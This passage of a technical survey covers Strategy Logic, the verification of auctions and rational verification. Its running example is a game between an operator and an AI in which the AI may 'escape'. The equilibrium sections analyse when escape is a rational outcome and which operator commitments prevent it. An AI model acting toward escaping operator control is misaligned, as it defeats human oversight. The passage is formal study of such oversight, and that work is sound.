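The equilibrium formula fits into Boolean-goal SL because it combines its goals with Boolean connectives, without nesting one inside another. Mogavero and colleagues describe the older logics as restricted forms of SL fragments. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman's logic is Boolean-goal SL for two players who take turns and do not share strategies. ATL* is one-goal SL without strategy sharing and with at most one switch between ∃ and ∀. Simple-goal SL restricts one-goal SL in the same way that ATL restricts ATL*.

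### What one-goal SL adds to ATL*

One-goal SL cannot compare strategies across different runs, but it allows quantifiers in any order. In ATL*, the members of a coalition either choose without any information about their opponents' strategies or, in formulas about what the opponents cannot prevent, reply to all of them. With three agents there is a case in between:

∀x ∃y ∀z (α, x)(β, y)(γ, z) X p.

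Here β can choose a strategy in response to α's but not to γ's. A typical use is in security, where an attacker sees the defender's arrangements before acting but cannot predict everything else. Catta and colleagues write a one-step version of this formula for this case.

To prove that ATL* cannot express the formula, Mogavero and colleagues construct two games. In the first, each agent plays 0 or 1, and p becomes true if α and β match. The formula is true, since β can copy α. The second game adds an action 2. If α plays 0, β can still ensure p by playing 0, and if α plays 1, β can ensure it by playing 1. If α plays 2, the result depends on γ:

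| α plays 2 | γ plays 0 | γ plays 1 | γ plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **β plays 0** | p | not p | p |
| **β plays 1** | not p | p | not p |
| **β plays 2** | not p | not p | not p |

No row has p in every column, so β has no reply that guarantees p, and the formula is false. But every column has p in at least one row, so β could succeed if it also knew γ's choice. ATL* can express only whether β succeeds when it knows both other choices or neither, and in both games β succeeds if it knows both and fails if it knows neither. Mogavero and colleagues also checked the other possible coalitions and found no ATL* formula that distinguishes the games.

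### Strategies that depend on what never happens

In an SL formula that begins ∀x ∃y, the choice of strategy y may depend on the whole of strategy x, including what x prescribes in situations that never arise.

Mogavero and colleagues prove that this matters with a formula about a single agent, such as a person who sets a lamp to on or off in each round. The formula requires that for every strategy x there is a strategy y that sets the lamp differently from x in the first round and the same as x in the second.

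1. Suppose x turns the lamp on in the first round and leaves it on in the second. Then y must turn it off and then on.
2. Now change x in one respect: after turning the lamp on, it turns it off again. Then y must keep the lamp off in both rounds.
3. The two versions of x differ only in what they prescribe after the lamp has been on. In the run that y produces, the lamp is off after the first round, and in that situation both versions of x prescribe the same thing.

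So y's second move depends on the move x prescribes after a history that does not occur in y's own run. The formula is true in SL because a suitable y exists for each x. But someone following y by watching the lamp, without a full description of x, could not know what to do in the second round.

*Dependence maps* make this precise. A dependence map takes a strategy for every ∀ variable and returns one for every ∃ variable. Each returned strategy may depend only on the ∀ variables that come before its own variable in the formula. A formula of the form "quantifiers, then the rest" is true if and only if some dependence map makes the rest true whatever strategies the ∀ variables take. A dependence map is *elementary* if we can work it out one history at a time, so that y's action after a given history depends only on x's action after the same history.

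Only a small minority of maps are elementary. With two actions and three histories, an agent has 2³ = 8 strategies, so there are 8⁸, or about 17 million, ways to assign a reply y to each x. An elementary map needs only a rule for each history that takes x's action to y's action. Each history has four possible rules, so there are 4³ = 64 elementary maps.

In one-goal SL, elementary maps are always enough. An algorithm can therefore choose actions one history at a time instead of searching through whole strategies, which is why model checking for one-goal SL is no harder than for ATL*. Boolean-goal SL lacks this property, as the lamp formula shows. The equilibrium formula does not have this problem, because we can quantify x and y before the alternative strategies, so that x and y don't depend on any other strategy.

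Whether a logic should allow the wider kind of dependence depends on what ∃y stands for. If x is a published program, whoever designs y can read it and work out what it would do in any situation, so full dependence is reasonable. If y belongs to an agent that only sees events as they happen, Gardy and colleagues' remark that such a dependence "may not be realistic" applies.

They also argue that elementary maps are too strict. An elementary y can never react to a strategy that comes later in the formula, even though an agent playing the game would have seen what that strategy did in earlier rounds. Their *timeline* dependences let y use the past actions of every ∀ strategy. But when truth requires a restricted kind of map, a formula and its negation may both lack one, so neither is true. Gardy and colleagues therefore identify a fragment of SL in which, with timeline dependences, exactly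 one of the two is always true.

### Is there any game in which the formula is true?

Model checking starts from a given game. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula is true in at least one game. A designer might check this before building a system, because no system can meet a contradictory specification.

No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every SL formula. In a second paper, *Reasoning About Strategies*, Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) first show that some SL formulas are satisfiable only in games with infinitely many actions. They then encode a tiling problem in SL, namely whether tiles of given kinds can cover an infinite grid, with matching edges, so that one particular tile keeps recurring. Harel had proved that no algorithm solves this problem. Satisfiability remains undecidable when SL is restricted to Boolean goals, but for one-goal SL it is decidable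 in time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, the same as for ATL*. The proof for one-goal SL again relies on choosing actions one history at a time.

The tiling result would make satisfiability for SL Σ¹₁-hard, which would mean that no list of axioms and rules could generate all of SL's valid formulas. Catta and colleagues have reopened the question of whether SL has such a list. If it does, the claim of Σ¹₁-hardness must be wrong, though satisfiability could still be undecidable, as it is for ordinary first-order logic. Catta and colleagues' own logic deals with single steps and also has names for particular actions. It has a complete list of axioms, which they say is the first for any variant of SL. Satisfiability is undecidable for that logic too.

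### Comparing whole runs

SL can compare what two strategies achieve, but it evaluates each run separately. It can express that x reaches the target within three steps and z does not, but not that x reaches it sooner than z, however long either takes, because this requires following both runs at the same time.

A property of several runs taken together is a *hyperproperty*. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, extend ATL* with variables for runs and add the option of forcing agents to share a strategy. Let π be a run in which coalition A plays its strategies, and π′ a run in which another coalition A′ plays its own. The core of their formula for "A can reach the goal sooner than A′" is

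(¬goal on π′) U (goal on π ∧ ¬goal on π′).

The full formula is true when A has strategies such that, for every resulting run π and all strategies of A′, some run π′ resulting from the strategies of A′ makes this core true. In the running example, the operator can reach *stopped* sooner than the AI can, because the operator needs only one round, while for every strategy of the AI there is a run in which the operator waits and the system has not stopped after one round.

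Another of their examples concerns a team of robots that should all run the same software. An engineer may want to know whether the robots can reach a target as quickly with one shared strategy as they could with different ones. The formula compares a run in which they must share a strategy with runs in which they need not.

The version without sharing, *HyperATL* (2022), was used mainly in security, where a typical requirement is that an observer of a system cannot work out a secret input. This requirement is about pairs of runs, because two runs with different secrets should look the same from outside. Model checking remains decidable for both logics, even though they can compare runs in ways that SL cannot.

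## Writing the requirements of auctions and other mechanisms

Auctions are a good test of Strategy Logic (SL) because the quality of an auction's rules depends on the behaviour they encourage. In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins, but the winner pays the second-highest bid. This rule is designed so that nobody has a reason to bid anything except what the item is worth to them. Pauly and Wooldridge proposed using ATL to verify auctions and voting rules in 2003, but concluded that it still lacked preferences and equilibria. In *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (2021), Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues argue that a version of SL with numbers provides both.

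### Four requirements

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do, what outcome follows, and who pays what. Each participant has a private *type*, which in an auction for one item is what the item is worth to them. A participant's *utility* is the value of what they get minus what they pay. Designers usually want some of the following:

- **Strategyproofness:** reporting one's true type is a dominant strategy for everybody.
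- **Individual rationality:** nobody ends up with negative utility, so nobody loses by taking part.
- **Efficiency:** the outcome has the highest possible total value to the participants. An efficient auction gives the item to whoever values it most.
- **Budget balance:** in the strong form, all payments add up to zero, so some participants pay and others receive. The weak form only rules out a deficit.

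No mechanism can always have all of them. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) strengthens an impossibility result of Green and Laffont. It proves that a strategyproof mechanism without randomness can have strong budget balance only if it has a "sink agent". The mechanism ignores this agent's valuation when it chooses the outcome, and gives the agent the other participants' payments. For example, two housemates could hold a second-price auction for a parking space and give the money to a third. Nobody has a reason to lie and the money stays in the house, but the third housemate cannot get the space even if she values it most.

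### Numbers in place of truth values

Formulas in ordinary SL can only be true or false, so SL has no direct way to say that one utility is higher than another. Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025) describe a workaround in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* that adds a separate basic fact for each threshold, such as "Ann's utility is at least 1". If all values and bids are 1, 2 or 3, Ann's utility lies between −2 and 2, and four thresholds are enough. If values and bids can be any whole number from 1 to 300, the number of thresholds rises to 598. Budget balance is even harder to express, because the formula has to list every combination of payments that adds up to zero.

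*Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) introduced SL[F], a quantitative Strategy Logic whose formulas take values between 0 and 1. F is the set of functions that formulas may use. Maubert and colleagues extend the range down to −1, so that a value can also represent something an agent gives away, and add an operator for knowledge.

| Formula | Its value |
|---|---|
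| true, false | 1, −1 |
| ¬φ | the value of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∨ ψ, φ ∧ ψ | the larger of the two values, the smaller of the two |
| ∃x φ, ∀x φ | the highest value that any strategy x gives φ, the lowest |
| F φ, G φ | the highest value of φ along the run, the lowest |

F can include addition, subtraction and comparisons. The formula φ ≤ ψ has value 1 if the value of φ is at most that of ψ, and −1 otherwise. Amounts of money have to fit between −1 and 1, so the modeller divides them all by a constant. (The examples below leave this out.)

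A mechanism is then a concurrent game structure with numbers attached to its states for types, allocations and payments. It has one starting state for each combination of types, and every run reaches a final state that repeats forever.

Let u be the formula for Ann's utility, the value of what she has minus her payment, and let *over* have value 1 in final states and −1 elsewhere. The formula F(over ∧ u) gives her utility at the end of the auction. The operator ∧ takes the smaller of two values, so over ∧ u is −1 before the auction ends and u afterwards. F takes the highest value along the run.

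Strategyproofness for Ann, with t as the strategy of bidding her true value, is

∀x ∀y [(Ann, x)(Bob, y) F(over ∧ u) ≤ (Ann, t)(Bob, y) F(over ∧ u)].

In words, whatever Bob does, no strategy gives Ann more than bidding honestly does. The auction is strategyproof if this formula and the matching one for Bob have value 1 in every starting state.

### Checking two auctions

Suppose Ann and Bob each bid 1, 2 or 3 for an item worth 1, 2 or 3 to each of them, and Ann wins ties. Each cell in the last two columns of the table lists Ann's utility if Bob bids 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

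| Ann's value | Ann's bid | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (honest) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0, −1, −2 | −2, −2, −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2 (honest) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 0, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 3 (honest) | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

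In the second-price auction, no dishonest bid gives a higher utility than the honest one in any position, so Ann's formula has value 1. Bob's does too, although he loses ties. Honest bidding never gives a negative utility, so the auction is individually rational, and it is efficient because the item goes to whoever values it most. It has weak but not strong budget balance, since the winner's payment does not go back to the bidders.

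The first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, already fails when Ann's value is 2. If Bob bids 1, she gets 1 by bidding 1 and 0 by bidding honestly, so the formula has value −1. If her value is 3, she has no dominant strategy at all, because her best reply to a bid of 1 is 1 and her best reply to a bid of 2 is 2.

### Several rounds and private values

Maubert and colleagues' main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls step by step until a bidder accepts. In their definition, a mechanism *implements* a target if, for each combination of types, some equilibrium leads to the target outcome. Their target for the Dutch auction is that the bidder with the highest type wins and pays her full value. Equilibrium outcomes are also individually rational, since a bidder who always waits gets 0. The payments never add up to a deficit.

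The weak point is the word "some". Suppose the item is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, the price starts at 3 and falls by 1 each round, and Ann wins ties. In one equilibrium, both accept at 3. Ann gains nothing, but she would also gain nothing by waiting, because Bob would take the item. In another equilibrium, both wait and accept at 1, and Ann gains 2. The first equilibrium hits the target exactly, but it relies on Bob being ready to pay 3 for something worth 1 to him. He would risk that only if he were sure Ann would accept too, and he doesn't know her value.

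Economists usually deal with this by giving each bidder probabilities for the other bidders' values. Maubert and colleagues leave out such beliefs, but *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) includes them, using a probabilistic version of SL to express equilibria in which bidders maximise their expected utility. This is the natural way to analyse a first-price auction. In the table, if Ann's value is 3, she should bid 1 if Bob is more likely to bid 1 than 2, and 2 if he is more likely to bid 2. Checking such equilibria is decidable for memoryless strategies.

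The knowledge operator is used to express how much money an auction raises when bidders know something about each other. The value of "Ann knows φ" is the lowest value of φ in any state that Ann cannot tell apart from the actual one. Suppose again that the item is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and that Bob has learned that Ann's value is at least 2. Ann knows that somebody values the item at 3 or more, and Bob knows that somebody values it at 2 or more. The benchmark for revenue is the second-highest of these amounts, which is 2, whereas a second-price auction would raise only 1. Chen and Micali designed a one-round auction whose revenue in equilibrium comes as close to this benchmark as the designer likes. Maubert and colleagues write a formula that expresses whether an auction with several rounds does as well, with the benchmark based on what the bidders know just before the last round.

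Memoryless strategies are a limitation when the same bidders meet repeatedly, because bidders can learn from earlier rounds. Search engines, for instance, sell advertising space next to a keyword in repeated auctions. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) considers only strategies up to a certain complexity, on the assumption that bidders use simple ones. Model checking is then no harder than for memoryless strategies. The paper proves that its logic and SL[F] can each express properties that the other cannot, so an equilibrium among simple strategies is a different concept from an equilibrium among all strategies.

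Two further variants change what the formulas can describe. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) adds an operator that lowers the value of a goal the longer it takes to achieve, which can represent bidders who dislike delay. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) covers auctions in which news of the sale spreads through a network, and the seller may have to pay her neighbours to pass it on.

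### What checking costs

Model checking in Maubert and colleagues' logic is PSPACE-complete for memoryless strategies, so the memory the algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the formula, although the running time may grow exponentially. This is no harder than checking the same kind of temporal formula without strategies. A finite game has finitely many memoryless strategies, so the algorithm can try them one by one, and each run starts to repeat after at most as many steps as there are states.

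The difficulty is the size of the game, which needs a starting state for every combination of types. The example above needs 9, while an auction with ten bidders and a hundred possible values each needs 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

### Generating the rules from the requirements

A computer could also search for an auction that meets the requirements, rather than check a given one. *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is impossible in general, because satisfiability is undecidable for SL[F], as it is for SL. It becomes possible if the numbers in the game come from a fixed finite list and either the possible actions are fixed in advance or the agents take turns. A formula then has only finitely many possible values, and the algorithm tries them from highest to lowest until it finds a game that achieves one.

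One example from Mittelmann and colleagues is based on the Japanese auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder still accepts it. Eight formulas describe how the price, the winner and the payments work. A ninth requires that, for every combination of types, some Nash equilibrium is individually rational and efficient. They prove that a game with the highest possible value, 1, exists, and their algorithm would find it.

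Numerical values also help when the requirements conflict. No mechanism can be both efficient and strictly budget-balanced in general, so a yes-or-no search for one would fail, but the quantitative search can return the mechanism that comes closest to efficiency. However, the formulas in these examples measure the *best* equilibrium. The resulting mechanism may also have worse equilibria, and the specification doesn't ensure that participants choose the best one.

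In the worst case, the examples take triply exponential time in the length of the specification, mainly because of the formulas about equilibria. For example, 2^(2^(2^n)) is 65,536 for n = 2 and about 10⁷⁷ for n = 3. Mittelmann and colleagues correctly point out that specifications are usually short, but theirs are not that short. Neither this work nor the 2021 verification paper reports an implementation, so it is hard to know how closely the worst case reflects practice.

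Strategic logic can also describe what a buyer wants. A social law restricts what agents may do, as traffic rules do. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) designs an auction for obtaining such restrictions from self-interested agents, and uses a set of ATL formulas to express how much the resulting system is worth. The formulas are an input to the auction, and the proof that it is truthful is ordinary mathematics.

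### Compared with a proof on paper

A model checker adds almost nothing for the second-price auction. A bidder's bid affects whether she wins but not the price she would pay, and an honest bid wins only at prices she is willing to pay. This argument holds for any number of bidders and any bids, while the table covers only two bidders and three bids.

The restriction to finitely many bids can even be misleading. A first-price auction in which a tie leaves the item unsold is strategyproof if the only possible values and bids are 1 and 2, because a bidder gains only by winning with a bid below their value, and the only such bid, 1, never wins. If we add 3 as a possible value and bid, the auction is no longer strategyproof, since a bidder with value 3 can gain 1 by bidding 2 against a bid of 1.

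Model checking is more useful for rules with many stages or odd exceptions, where nobody has a neat proof. It needs no human guidance and can be repeated after each change to the rules. When a check of strategyproofness fails, it produces a profitable lie, such as Ann's bid of 1 above. Proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof, are an alternative that can handle probabilities and unlimited numbers of bidders, but a person has to help construct the proof. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* gives another reason to want machine-checkable proofs. Bidders who are not convinced that honesty is best may strategise anyway, which pushes designers towards mechanisms simple enough for everybody to understand.

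### Checking the messages of negotiating language models

Some language-model agents now negotiate with each other through Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025. It standardises how agents exchange messages, but does nothing to make the result efficient or honest bidding worthwhile. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a program that sits between the agents and compares each message with the rules of the auction or negotiation. For example, it blocks a bid that would reach other bidders before the auction closes, and it flags but lets through an offer that is worse for its sender than the sender's last one. They call this "much lighter-weight than full model checking", but it checks only the messages that agents send, and proves nothing about what they could gain by sending others.

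The tests used two Llama models. In a bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods, and each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, and splitting both goods evenly yields 300. With a fixed message format, all negotiations ended in agreement. Adding the checks made the results less variable but hardly changed the average. It rose from 76% to 78% of the maximum for the smaller model and fell from 84% to 83% for the larger. A third task, dividing chores among three agents, succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts.

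The second-price auction had three bidders, and the checks were switched on. In all 30 trials with each model, the bidder with the highest valuation, 90, won the item. The larger model bid exactly 90 every time. The smaller one did so once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The auction was strategyproof in both cases, but one model did not bid its true value. This description is more accurate than Albayaydh and Zhao's conclusion that strategyproofness held for one model and not for the other. In their example, the winner values the item at 90 and the next-highest value is 65, so the winner loses nothing by bidding 75 if the others bid honestly, just as Ann with a value of 3 loses nothing by bidding 2 against a bid of 1. The checks could not have caught the low bid, because 75 is a legal message and only the bidder knows its true value.

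## What agents with goals will do: rational verification

Strategyproofness and implementation concern what bidders will do if they pursue their own interests. *Rational verification* extends this question to any system of agents. Ordinary model checking covers every possible run, and ATL covers the runs that a coalition can force. Rational verification covers only the runs that can result when the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

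Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, argue that when a property fails, it may fail only on runs in which some agent acts against its own interests, and that such runs are irrelevant if the agents are rational. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) addresses systems that combine ordinary control code, autonomous robots and human users. Nobody can specify exactly how a human user will behave, but a designer may know what the user wants.

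### Three questions about equilibria

In the basic setting, each agent has a goal in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the operators X, F, G and U but not ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. An agent prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that doesn't, and is otherwise indifferent. Strategies involve no chance, so each equilibrium produces one run. For a property φ, which the agents themselves need not care about, there are three questions:

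- **Non-emptiness:** does the game have a Nash equilibrium?
- **E-Nash:** does φ hold in at least one Nash equilibrium?
- **A-Nash:** does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?

Suppose the operator and the AI in the running game have the same goal, G running. If the operator always waits and the AI always works, both reach their goal, so this is an equilibrium.

There is also an equilibrium that ends in escape. The operator's strategy is "wait once, then stop", and the AI's is "leave at once".

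- If the operator alone changes strategy, the AI still leaves in the first round. The system ends up stopped or escaped.
- If the AI alone changes strategy, the best it can do is work in the first round. The operator then stops the system in the second.

Neither agent can reach its goal by changing only its own strategy, so neither has a reason to change. The answer to E-Nash for G ¬escaped is therefore yes, and the answer to A-Nash is no, although neither agent wants an escape. This is partly because the goals are all-or-nothing, so an agent that cannot keep the system running is indifferent between a stop and an escape.

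### Guessing the winners

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, answer E-Nash with a four-step procedure:

1. Guess which agents will reach their goals. These are the winners, and the rest are the losers.
2. For each loser, find its *punishment region*, the set of states from which the other agents together can keep it from its goal whatever it does.
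3. Delete every state that is outside some loser's region. Also delete every combination of actions from which a loser could leave its region by changing only its own action.
4. Search what is left for a run that satisfies φ and all the winners' goals.

If the search fails, the procedure tries another set of winners. With n agents there are 2ⁿ sets.

Winners need no further checking, since they cannot improve on reaching their goals. For a loser, step 2 is the kind of question that ATL* can express. The AI's punishment region consists of the states where ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ applied to the negation of the AI's goal is true. Rational verification therefore still relies on worst-case guarantees, but uses them to work out what would happen to an agent that deviated.

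In the running game with the shared goal, the AI can defeat the operator's goal from *running* by leaving, and the operator can defeat the AI's by stopping. In the other two states the goal has already failed. All three states therefore lie in both regions, and if the guess is that nobody wins, step 3 deletes nothing and the search can return any run, including one that ends in escape. So every run of this game is the outcome of some equilibrium. Assuming rationality rules out no runs, and A-Nash gives the same answers as ordinary model checking of every run.

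If the AI wants to escape and the operator wants to prevent it, the game with two gates has no equilibrium, so A-Nash holds trivially for every φ. A "yes" to A-Nash therefore means little unless the answer to non-emptiness is also "yes".

#### Why the procedure is correct

If a losing agent could leave its punishment region during a run, that run cannot come from an equilibrium. For any fixed plan the others follow from there, the agent has a reply that achieves its goal.

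Conversely, suppose the search finds a run. Each agent can then play its part in the run as long as everyone else does and, if one agent deviates, join the others in punishing that agent forever. No loser gains by deviating, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

This argument applies only to goals that do not depend on how a run began, such as "the system grants requests infinitely often". The shared goal G running qualifies in the running game because the game never returns to *running* after leaving it. A goal such as "stopped within three rounds" does not qualify, because whether an agent can still succeed depends on how many rounds have passed. For goals that depend on how a run began, the 2020 paper first enlarges the game so that each state also records each agent's progress toward its goal. The record can be doubly exponentially large in the length of the goal.

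#### Reducing one question to another

A-Nash reduces to E-Nash, since φ holds in every equilibrium exactly if ¬φ holds in none. E-Nash reduces to non-emptiness if we add two agents to the game, who each place a coin heads or tails up. One wants "φ, or the coins match" and the other wants "φ, or the coins differ". If φ is true, both get what they want. Otherwise, one of them loses and could win by turning its coin over. The enlarged game therefore has an equilibrium exactly if the original has one in which φ holds.

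### What checking equilibria costs

For LTL goals, all three questions are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time is doubly exponential in the worst case. The 2022 paper takes two approaches to finding cases with lower complexity.

One way to make rational verification easier to compute is to restrict goals to a form called GR(1), which requires that if each of certain events happens infinitely often, then so does each of certain others. For example, G F request → G F granted means that if requests happen infinitely often, so do grants. To track such a goal, the algorithm needs only two counters per agent instead of a very large record.

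The other replaces goals with numbers. Each state has a value for each agent, and each agent wants the highest possible long-run average of its values. The algorithm guesses a threshold for each agent instead of guessing the winners. The threshold is an upper bound on the average that agent could get if it deviated and the others punished it. A run comes from an equilibrium if it gives every agent at least its threshold.

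| Agents' goals | Form of φ | Cost of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Long-run average | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average | GR(1) | NP-complete |

The complexity in the third row is exponential in the number of agents. NP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, but a proposed solution is easy to check. A-Nash has the complexity listed in each of the first four rows, but in the last row it is in coNP, where a counterexample is easy to check.

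With average payoffs, one can also ask how good an equilibrium is for the agents as a group. Deciding whether some equilibrium satisfies φ and gives the agents a total payoff of at least t is no harder than E-Nash. The same holds if, instead, the worst-off agent must get at least t.

All these results assume that every agent can see the state of the game. With imperfect information and more than two agents, no algorithm can decide in general whether an equilibrium exists.

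### The EVE tool

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, implements the punishment algorithm for LTL goals. The user describes each agent as a small program that lists its available moves in each situation, and gives each agent a goal. EVE answers the three questions and, if it finds an equilibrium, returns the strategies.

In one example, two robots move on a grid with obstacles. Each robot's goal is to reach the opposite corner, and both must move at every step. An engineer wants to know whether some equilibrium gets both robots to their corners without a crash, which is an E-Nash problem. The answer depends on whether each robot can move safely back and forth between two squares while the other passes. Solving E-Nash took 49 seconds on average on random 7 × 7 grids with 21 obstacles.

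The main speed test used a protocol in which servers hold copies of the same data. Each server either serves clients or "gossips" (exchanges updates with other servers), and its goal is to gossip infinitely often. Times are in seconds, with a limit of two hours.

| Servers | Transitions | Non-emptiness | E-Nash | A-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 2.3 | 36 | 26 |
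| 6 | 729 | 17 | 634 | 336 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 203 | over limit | over limit |
| 8 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over limit | over limit |

Two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, exceeded the limit on E-Nash and A-Nash with five servers. Neither supports these questions directly, so both were run using the trick with two extra agents, which makes the problem larger. On non-emptiness, where the comparison is fairer, PRALINE took 5,156 seconds with seven servers, while EVE took 203.

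EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one server serves clients infinitely often. But this property holds on every run, whatever the servers' goals, because the rules send all the servers back to serving in the next step if they are all gossiping at once. Gutierrez and colleagues use these examples only to measure performance, and the examples don't show how often assuming rationality changes the answer for a real protocol.

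Translating the agents' programs and goals into the enlarged game takes most of the time. Finding an equilibrium in that game is comparatively fast.

#### Knowing whom to punish

EVE sometimes finds an equilibrium where the other two tools find none, because its strategies can respond to the other agents' actions, while theirs respond only to the sequence of states. With three or more agents, two different agents may be able to cause the same unexpected state, and the others then need to see the actions to know which one to punish.

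Gutierrez and colleagues tested this on two versions of a three-player game. The versions were *bisimilar*, meaning they match each other step by step and satisfy the same temporal properties. EVE found equilibria in both, but PRALINE found them in only one. For two-player games with temporal goals, *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) proves that strategies based on states are enough.

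### Threats that nobody would carry out

The punishing agents in the algorithm may have to sacrifice their own goals. Suppose the AI first chooses whether to work or sit idle, and if it sits idle, the operator chooses whether to tolerate this or stop the system. The AI wants to sit idle without being stopped, and the operator wants the system not to be stopped.

In one Nash equilibrium, the AI works because the operator plans to stop it if it sits idle, so idling would gain it nothing. But if the AI did sit idle, carrying out the threat would defeat the operator's own goal.

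*Subgame-perfect equilibria* exclude such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur when the agents follow those strategies. In this game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the AI sits idle and the operator tolerates it. The answer to "does the AI work in some equilibrium?" is therefore yes for Nash equilibria but no for subgame-perfect equilibria.

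Under the stricter definition, escape is still an equilibrium outcome in the running game with a shared goal. Suppose, as before, that the operator waits once and then stops, and that the AI leaves whenever the system is still running. After any history that ends in *running*, each agent's plan prevents the other from reaching the goal, so neither gains by changing its own plan.

Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, studies the problem of deciding whether a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives each agent a payoff within a given range. This problem is NP-complete for long-run average payoffs and for *parity* goals, the form that goals take in EVE's enlarged game. So requiring subgame perfection does not make the search for an equilibrium intractable, although enlarging the game still takes a lot of computation.

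#### Fixing one agent's strategy

E-Nash and A-Nash treat all agents alike, but an engineer usually controls one of them. In Brice's version of rational verification, the engineer fixes that agent's strategy and checks whether φ holds against all rational responses by the others.

In the running game, suppose again that the AI wants G running. If the operator commits to waiting forever, the AI's only rational response is to work forever, so it never escapes. If the operator commits to waiting once and then stopping, the AI cannot reach its goal, so every response is equally rational, including leaving at once. The second commitment looks more cautious, but only the first guarantees that a rational AI won't escape. That guarantee depends entirely on the AI's goal, because an AI that wanted to escape would do so if the operator waited forever.

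This definition also has a problem when a strategy has no rational response, because the strategy then passes the test trivially. This can happen in games with long-run average payoffs, where subgame-perfect equilibria need not exist. Brice instead requires φ to hold against every response that is as rational as possible, meaning that any gains from deviating are as small as the game allows.

### Agents that can make agreements

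The operator and the AI could avoid the escape by changing their strategies together, but Nash equilibrium only covers changes by one agent at a time. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* extends rational verification to agents who can make binding agreements. It assumes that some mechanism enforces these agreements but does not model that mechanism.

The central concept is the *core*, the set of strategy choices from which no coalition has a *beneficial deviation*. A coalition has a beneficial deviation if none of its members reaches its goal under the current choice of strategies and they have a joint strategy that achieves all their goals whatever the others do. E-Core and A-Core are the E-Nash and A-Nash problems with the core in place of the set of Nash equilibria.

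In the running game with a shared goal, every outcome except running forever leaves both agents dissatisfied, and together they can switch to waiting and working. Running forever is therefore the only outcome in the core, so the answer to A-Core for G ¬escaped is yes.

The core is never empty, unlike the set of Nash equilibria, which can be. From any choice of strategies, a coalition with a beneficial deviation can switch to it, which permanently guarantees its members' goals. Any later coalition that wants to deviate consists only of agents whose goals are unmet, so it cannot include these members. Each switch therefore adds to the agents whose goals are guaranteed, and the process ends in the core after at most as many switches as there are agents.

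ATL* cannot define Nash equilibrium, but it can define the core, because a beneficial deviation from the core must succeed whatever the other agents do, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ expresses exactly this condition. E-Core and A-Core are still 2EXPTIME-complete for two or more agents, like their Nash counterparts.

#### When the core includes too much

The core can contain outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. Suppose the running game has only its first round, the operator wants the system to be running afterwards, and the AI wants to have escaped. "Wait" against "work" is not a Nash equilibrium, because the AI would do better by leaving. But it is in the core, because the operator might respond by stopping the system, so the AI cannot guarantee an escape by leaving.

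The operator has no good reason to respond like that, because stopping defeats her own goal too. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* therefore also defines a *strong core*, in which a threat counts only if everyone who was reaching their goal before the deviation still reaches it after the threat is carried out. "Wait" against "work" is not in the strong core. The paper proves that the strong core is never empty in games with two or three agents. It defines the strong core using Strategy Logic, and its algorithm for E-Core and A-Core under this definition takes triply exponential time.

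Brice considers *strong secure equilibria*, in which no coalition can harm another agent without also harming one of its own members. Brice argues that these equilibria suit protocols among agents who do not trust each other.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

A designer who already has a strategy for each agent may only want to know whether these strategies form an equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies this question for games with a fixed number of rounds, in which both the agents and the environment may act at random. Each agent wants to maximise its probability of reaching one of its target states.

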